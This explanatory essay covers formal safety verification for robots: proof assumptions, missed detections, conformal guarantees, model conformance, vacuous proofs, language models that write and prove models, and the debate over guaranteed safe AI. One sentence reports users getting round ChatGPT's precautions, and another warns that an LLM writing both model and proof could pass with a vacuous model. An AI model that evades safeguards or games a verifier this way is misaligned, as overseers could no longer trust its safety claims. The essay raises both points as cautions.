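Engineers need three more claims to get from this formula to "this machine will not drive into anyone", and no prover can check them. The numbers in the robot's computer must match the real robot and the real people around it. Every motion of the real robot must be among the runs of the model. And the formula after the square brackets must describe the harm that people want to prevent. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016) contrasts ordinary software, which engineers verify against a fixed and known model of the computer, with robots, whose designers know only part of the environment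 the robots will work in.

A proof makes the risk of a collision easier to estimate. If the moving robot hits someone, at least one of the proof's assumptions was false, so the probability of a collision is at most the sum of the probabilities that each assumption fails. Suppose that in an hour of driving there is a 1 in 100 chance that someone nearby runs, a 1 in 1,000 chance that the sensors miss a person, and a 1 in 10,000 chance that the brakes are too weak. If the other assumptions hold, the probability of a collision is at most 1.11% per hour. About nine tenths of this bound comes from runners, so better brakes would hardly lower it. The true risk is probably much smaller, because most runners never get in the robot's way.

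### People the sensors miss

The proof does not account for people the sensors miss. At 1 m/s, the corridor robot may accelerate if everyone it has detected is more than 2.36 m away. This condition also holds when it has detected nobody, so the robot can speed up near an undetected person without breaking the proved rules.

In *Decision-Level Error Attribution and Depth-Aware Safety Evaluation of Monocular RGB Human Tracking*, Taiwo and Ekechi (2026) measured how much it matters when a detector misses people. They ran a standard person detector on street videos and placed simulated, stationary robots in the scenes. The detector found 43% of the pedestrians in one scene and 26% in another.

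A small theorem covers a stopping rule that uses only the sideways distance between person and robot, as the camera sees it. This distance is never greater than the true one, so a robot that stops whenever this distance falls below a threshold cannot miss a danger, provided that the positions are correct. With positions marked by hand, the rule missed none of 73,026 dangerous events. With positions from the detector and a threshold of 0.5 m, it missed 39% of the dangerous moments in the first scene and 71% in the second. These misses don't contradict the theorem, because it assumes correct positions and the detector did not provide them. The cameras pointed down from above, an angle at which this detector does poorly, so a robot with a camera at head height would probably do better.

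Some detection failures are systematic. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body, tested automatic emergency braking on three 2023 car models, using a dummy in various kinds of clothing. According to Safety+Health's *Some automatic braking tech may not recognize hi-vis clothing, IIHS says*, the cars drove at 25 mph (40 km/h) under different lighting, and two of the three hit the dummy in most of the tests. IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) reports that such systems reduce pedestrian crashes by 27%, but that clothing meant to make people stand out to drivers may hide them from the systems. A detection rate measured on ordinary pedestrians would therefore be the wrong one to use for a warehouse where everyone wears a reflective vest.

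A second kind of sensor helps if it fails independently of the first. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, give the example of a car that detects objects by camera, radar and laser scanner. If a camera and a laser scanner each miss one person in 1,000, independently, both miss the same person once in a million. But if dust blinds both sensors in one case out of 10,000, both miss the person about once in 10,000, a hundred times as often.

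### Guarantees for perception

An object detector gives each candidate a confidence score, and the software ignores candidates below a threshold. A lower threshold means fewer missed people but more false alarms. Conformal risk control, a relative of conformal prediction, chooses the threshold using n labelled images. It takes the highest threshold for which

nR/(n + 1) + 1/(n + 1) ≤ α

R is the average share of objects that the detector misses in those images, and α is the share the designer tolerates. With 99 images and α = 20%, R may be at most 19.2%. The expected share of missed objects in a new image is then at most 20%, if the new image arises in the same way as the old ones.

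Nightfall breaks that condition. In *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026) used road images from clear days to set a detection threshold for a 20% miss rate, but the detector missed 28–36% of objects at night. Thresholds calibrated on night images brought the rate back to 20%, but with 43 to 117 false alarms per image, so a robot that braked for each one would never move. A 20% miss rate is also far too high for a safety system, although a robot gets many images of the same person and may detect them in a later one.

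Taylor and colleagues propose letting the designer choose the trade-off directly. If avoiding one missed object is worth λ false alarms, the software should keep a candidate whose probability of being real is p whenever λp ≥ 1 − p, or

p ≥ 1/(1 + λ)

With λ = 99, the detector keeps everything that is at least 1% likely to be real. Like any penalty, this does not limit how many people the detector misses. The researchers plan to add such a limit.

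Guarantees of this kind also differ in which errors they cover. Taylor and colleagues note that some methods guarantee accurate outlines only for objects the detector has found, so overlooking a person does not count as an error. Every such guarantee also measures errors against the labels, which can be wrong. *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (2025) shows a statue labelled as a person, so a detector that correctly ignores it is recorded as having missed someone. If nobody had labelled a real person, failing to detect them would not be recorded as a miss.

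### One dangerous failure in a million hours

In *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees*, Thumm, Frei and colleagues (2026) aimed for a much stricter guarantee for robot arms. The standard ISO 13849-1 grades safety-related control systems by their probability of a dangerous failure per hour. Collaborative robots commonly need level d, which requires a probability below one in a million.

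The system estimates a person's joint positions from two camera views and predicts them for the next 0.4 seconds. It draws a sphere around each predicted joint, using conformal prediction with a coverage rate of 99.99%. SARA shield then keeps the arm clear of the body regions these spheres define. Their median volume is less than a seventh of the volume that a speed limit of 2 m/s would require.

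A dangerous failure occurs only when a joint leaves its sphere and the arm also touches the person during a motion that the shield has approved. The researchers bounded the rate of such failures by multiplying three numbers.

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Safety checks per hour | 900,000 |
| Share of predictions in which some joint leaves its sphere | at most 1.3% |
| Chance that such an error leads to contact | at most about 8 in 100 billion |
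| Dangerous failures per hour | at most 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ |

The failed predictions were replayed at 265 billion random positions around a simulated arm, and four of these replays ended in contact.

Thumm and colleagues state the result with 99.999% confidence, but that figure covers only chance variation under their test conditions. The test recordings show a single actor, and the researchers removed motions faster than 2 m/s. The simulated person was in the arm's path for 2.3 minutes per hour. Someone working in its path for the whole hour would face roughly 26 times the risk, far above the limit for level d. The method also assumes that exactly one person is present throughout, so it doesn't cover a second person who walks in unnoticed. The researchers call the bound necessary but not sufficient for level d, partly because their system has no backup hardware.

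### Widening the model until it fits

Even with perfect sensors, brakes wear, floors get wet and loads vary. Liu (2024), in *Modeling and Identification for Formally Safe Human-Robot Interaction*, describes a condition under which a safety proof carries over from a model to a machine. If R(t) is the model's reachable set at time t and y(t) is what engineers measure on the real system at that time, then

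y(t) must lie in R(t)

for every permitted command and every time t. This is called reachset conformance. If it holds, the machine cannot get anywhere that the model cannot, including into a collision.

Engineers achieve conformance by adding uncertainty to the model and increasing it until the reachable set contains all measurements. Suppose the corridor robot's designer assumes braking at 1 m/s², but five tests with different loads give 1.02, 1.01, 0.97, 0.94 and 0.91 m/s². The smallest range containing them all is 0.91 to 1.02 m/s². The proof must then use the weakest braking, 0.91 m/s². At a speed of 1 m/s, the distance the robot needs to accelerate safely grows from 2.36 to 2.58 m. For linear systems, a computer can find the smallest sufficient uncertainty by linear programming, a fast and standard optimisation method.

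A crude model needs a lot of uncertainty to cover the measurements, which makes the robot overcautious. Liu compared models of a six-axis robot arm. The simplest one ignored the short delays before a command reaches the motors and before a measurement reaches the controller. Including a delay of one time step each way shrank the required reachable set by 88–93%, depending on the axis, so the robot could be less cautious without weakening the guarantee.

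Widening a model by adding possible runs works only for safety properties. If no run of the wider model ends in a collision, no run of the real robot does either, because the wider model includes them all. But a proof that at least one run reaches the goal may not hold for the real robot, which may be unable to perform that run.

Measurements can show that a model is not conformant, but they can't prove that it is, because there are infinitely many possible motions. For instance, the Zurich pedestrians included some who exceeded the speed limit assumed in Liu's model of walking, so that model was not strictly conformant. If 300 braking tests all fit a model, we can be 95% confident only that the chance of a misfit in the next test is below about 1%. At that rate, a robot that brakes 1,000 times a day could depart from its model an average of ten times a day. The 1% bound also applies only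 to brakes and floors like those in the tests. Liu suggests searching for tests at the edges of the model instead of choosing them at random, and checking conformance while the robot runs, as runtime monitors do.

### A hundred handovers

*An Assurance-based Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams* (Webster, Western and colleagues, 2016) compares a proof, a simulation and an experiment on the same task. A robot called BERT 2 picks up an object and hands it to a person once its sensors indicate that the person is looking at the object, has a hand on it and is pulling.

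A program examined every possible run of a finite-state model of the handover task and calculated a success rate of almost 100%. But 80 of 100 handovers succeeded in simulation, and 88 of 100 succeeded with the real robot and ten volunteers.

The formal model wrongly assumed that the robot would never drop the object and that it could repeat a failed sensor reading until one succeeded. In the experiments, a faulty reading usually spoiled the whole handover. Correcting the assumption about sensor readings lowered the calculated success rate to 90%, and also accounting for drops lowered it to 88.2%. The simulation, by contrast, overstated drops, with the gripper dropping the object in about 20% of runs, compared with 3% in a separate hardware test.

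After corrections, the formal model gave 88.0% and the simulation 87.8%. This agreement is only limited evidence that either is accurate, because the researchers had adjusted both using failure rates from the same experiments. An independent check would need new volunteers.

Each method also found something the others had missed. One of 500 later simulations crashed the robot's control software, a fault that never appeared in the experiments. In the experiments, people came within 10 cm of the robot. This never happened in the 500 simulations, so they did not test the requirement for such close encounters.

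### Harm that the property leaves out

Suppose the corridor robot carries hot soup. Someone steps out of a doorway, the robot brakes fully, and the soup spills on them. Passive safety holds because the robot never touched anyone while moving. None of the variables p, v, q and w describes the soup, so no proof about those variables could have revealed the danger.

A theorem prover cannot identify harms that the proof leaves out, so people have to look for them. Liu notes that ISO 12100, the general standard for safe machine design, centres on assessing and reducing risks. A designer who lists spilled soup as a risk can limit how hard the robot brakes, but the robot then needs more distance to stop, so the proof has to change.

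Writing a requirement as a formula can also change its meaning. BERT 2 was required to hand over the object if the person was ready. In the simulation, Webster and colleagues expressed "the person is ready" as "the sensors report that the person is ready". The simulated robot met this requirement in all 446 cases where it applied. In the experiments, where observers judged whether the person was ready, the robot failed in 10 of 98 cases because its sensors were wrong.

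### Proofs that any controller would pass

A proof may also succeed because the model is broken, as in the earlier example of a robot that could only accelerate. Logicians call such a proof vacuous. Small slips in the corridor model could have this effect:

| Slip | Effect |
|---|---|
| One engineer writes b > 0 for the braking rate and another writes b < 0 | No state satisfies the starting condition, so the theorem covers no drive at all |
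| Someone leaves out "t := 0", so the clock never restarts | All rounds together last at most 0.05 s |
| The motion requires v > 0 instead of v ≥ 0 | The robot starts at rest, so it can never move |
| The motion requires ‖p − q‖ > 0, on the grounds that bodies cannot overlap | The model leaves out every run that reaches a collision |

With the second slip, even a robot that always accelerates counts as safe if the person starts more than 8.2 cm away, because time runs out before they can meet.

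A simple test for all four slips is to replace the controller with an absurd one, such as "always accelerate". If the proof still succeeds, the model is at fault. Engineers can also try to prove that the robot can do something useful in at least one run, such as reach 1 m/s. This second test does not reveal contradictory starting conditions, because anything can be proved from a contradiction. To rule those out, engineers need an arithmetic solver to find at least one state that satisfies the starting conditions.

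Dotzel, Mitsch and Platzer (2023), in *A Usage-Aware Sequent Calculus for Differential Dynamic Logic*, present a more thorough method. Their proof rules record which parts of a model each step uses and list the parts that engineers could remove or weaken without invalidating the theorem. If the proof uses only the limits on the physics and none of the controller's conditions, the controller contributes nothing to safety and the model is suspect. They proved that the suggested changes are always valid and that the method can analyse any valid formula of the logic.

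Dotzel and colleagues give the example of a skydiver who may keep falling with a closed parachute only if three conditions hold. One of these, a height above 100 m, is unnecessary for proving that the skydiver lands slowly enough. In an informal reading of the proof, they also call the condition on speed unnecessary. But the whole theorem needs that condition, because without it the skydiver could fall freely for 10 seconds and hit the ground at about 100 m/s. The mistake shows how hard it is to judge by eye what a proof depends on.

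### Language models that write models and proofs

Writing a model in differential dynamic logic used to require an expert. Kabra, Laurent and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Autoformalize Kinematics?*, tested whether language models can do it. They asked three OpenAI models to formalize 20 difficult undergraduate physics problems about motion in differential game logic, an extension of differential dynamic logic in which two players make opposing choices. A program then checked whether each problem's known answer followed from the formal model.

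Given worked examples in the prompt and scored on the best of five attempts, o3 succeeded on 70% of the problems, GPT-4.1 on 45% and GPT-4o on 20%. No model solved the remaining six, but some of those attempts may have been correct, because the checking program could not handle them.

One of the problems shows how easily a vacuous model can arise. A point covers half of a distance at speed v₀. It then travels at v₁ for half of the remaining time and at v₂ for the other half. The average speed is

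2v₀(v₁ + v₂)/(2v₀ + v₁ + v₂)

A plausible formal model let one player choose how long each phase lasts. If that player always chooses zero, the point never moves, and any average speed counts as correct. The checking program caught this because it had the correct answer to compare against. It also required a minimum number of variables to change, which rules out some models in which nothing happens. A new robot has no known answer to check against, so engineers have to compare the model with measurements.

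*LLM-Powered Automatic Theorem Proving and Synthesis for Hybrid Systems and Games*, by Kabra, Laurent and colleagues (2026), automates the proofs. GPT-5 analyses the problem and writes a proof script, which KeYmaera X runs. If the script fails, GPT-5 summarises what went wrong and tries again. As with KeYmaera X's own proof search, a mistake by the language model can waste time but can't make KeYmaera X accept a false proof.

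The researchers tried the system on five hard cases: a train with air brakes, a chemical reaction, the cooling of a nuclear plant, animal populations and an electrical oscillator.

| Method | Cases proved |
|---|---|
| KeYmaera X's existing automation | 0 of 5 |
| GPT-5 with a full record of its attempts | 2 of 5 |
| GPT-5 with a summary after each attempt | 5 of 5 |

Each proof took at most eight runs and $24 in language model fees. A human expert had needed three days for the cooling problem. In four of the five cases, the system also worked out which control decisions are safe and recovered starting assumptions that the researchers had removed.

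Proofs that take this little effort would let designers verify combinations that used to be too much work, such as a robot with position errors, speed errors and weak brakes all at once. They don't show that the model is right. In the animal case, a forest department must keep predators and prey above minimum numbers. The proved strategy is to release exactly enough animals to reach the point where both populations stay constant. The model allows fractions of animals, such as 12.4 wolves, and assumes that the department can count every animal. In a real forest, the populations would miss the balance point and start to fluctuate, and the theorem does not cover how far they would fall.

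A system that writes both the model and the proof can succeed by writing a vacuous model, which is the easiest kind to prove safe. Engineers who use such a system therefore need to check for vacuity even more than those who write their models by hand.

### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues want to extend this kind of guarantee to AI in general. Their "guaranteed safe AI" has three parts: a world model that describes how the system affects its surroundings, a safety specification that defines acceptable effects, and a verifier that shows the system meets the specification in the model. The corridor proof is a small example in which the hybrid program is the world model, passive safety is the specification, and KeYmaera X is the verifier.

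They mainly argue that testing cannot rule out failures that nobody has found. Experts examined ChatGPT for months, yet users got round its precautions within a day of its release. They cite bridges as a precedent. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but better theory later cut the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade. They also warn that a test record can become outdated, for example if people start to drive more aggressively around self-driving cars. A proof that relies on assumptions about how people behave can become outdated in the same way.

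Critics doubt that anyone can write the world model. Dickson (2024) argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of symbolic rules, and that data about starting conditions are too poor to support strong guarantees. Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that modelling human biology is far beyond the state of the art. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists guaranteed safety as a research direction but describes sound abstractions of physical laws as still "challenging to construct".

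Dickson's objection is too strong for a robot that only has to avoid driving into people. The corridor proof needs limits on braking, reaction time and walking speed, not a complete model of the physics or exact starting data. If a position reading may be off by 10 cm, the robot keeps 10 cm more distance. Dalrymple and colleagues ask for this kind of deliberate overestimate wherever it is feasible. They also accept guarantees weaker than a proof, such as an upper limit on the probability of harm.

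The critics have a better case when the specification is "never harm anyone". A robot can startle someone into falling, and no equation predicts who will fall. Even the force limits for robot arms come from pressing on volunteers until it hurt, not from a theory of the body. Perception is equally hard to specify. According to the Singapore document, a physicist could program a method for steering a rocket, but not the method by which they recognise their own mother. Deciding whether a shape in a doorway is a person is like recognising one's mother, whereas a robot's stopping rule is more like steering a rocket.

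Hatfield-Dodds favours using AI to write verified software but considers it uncompetitive as a replacement for generally capable AI. Robot designers can use both by combining a learned planner with a verified filter. The filter makes the robot somewhat slower, though, and a buyer may prefer a faster machine without a guarantee.
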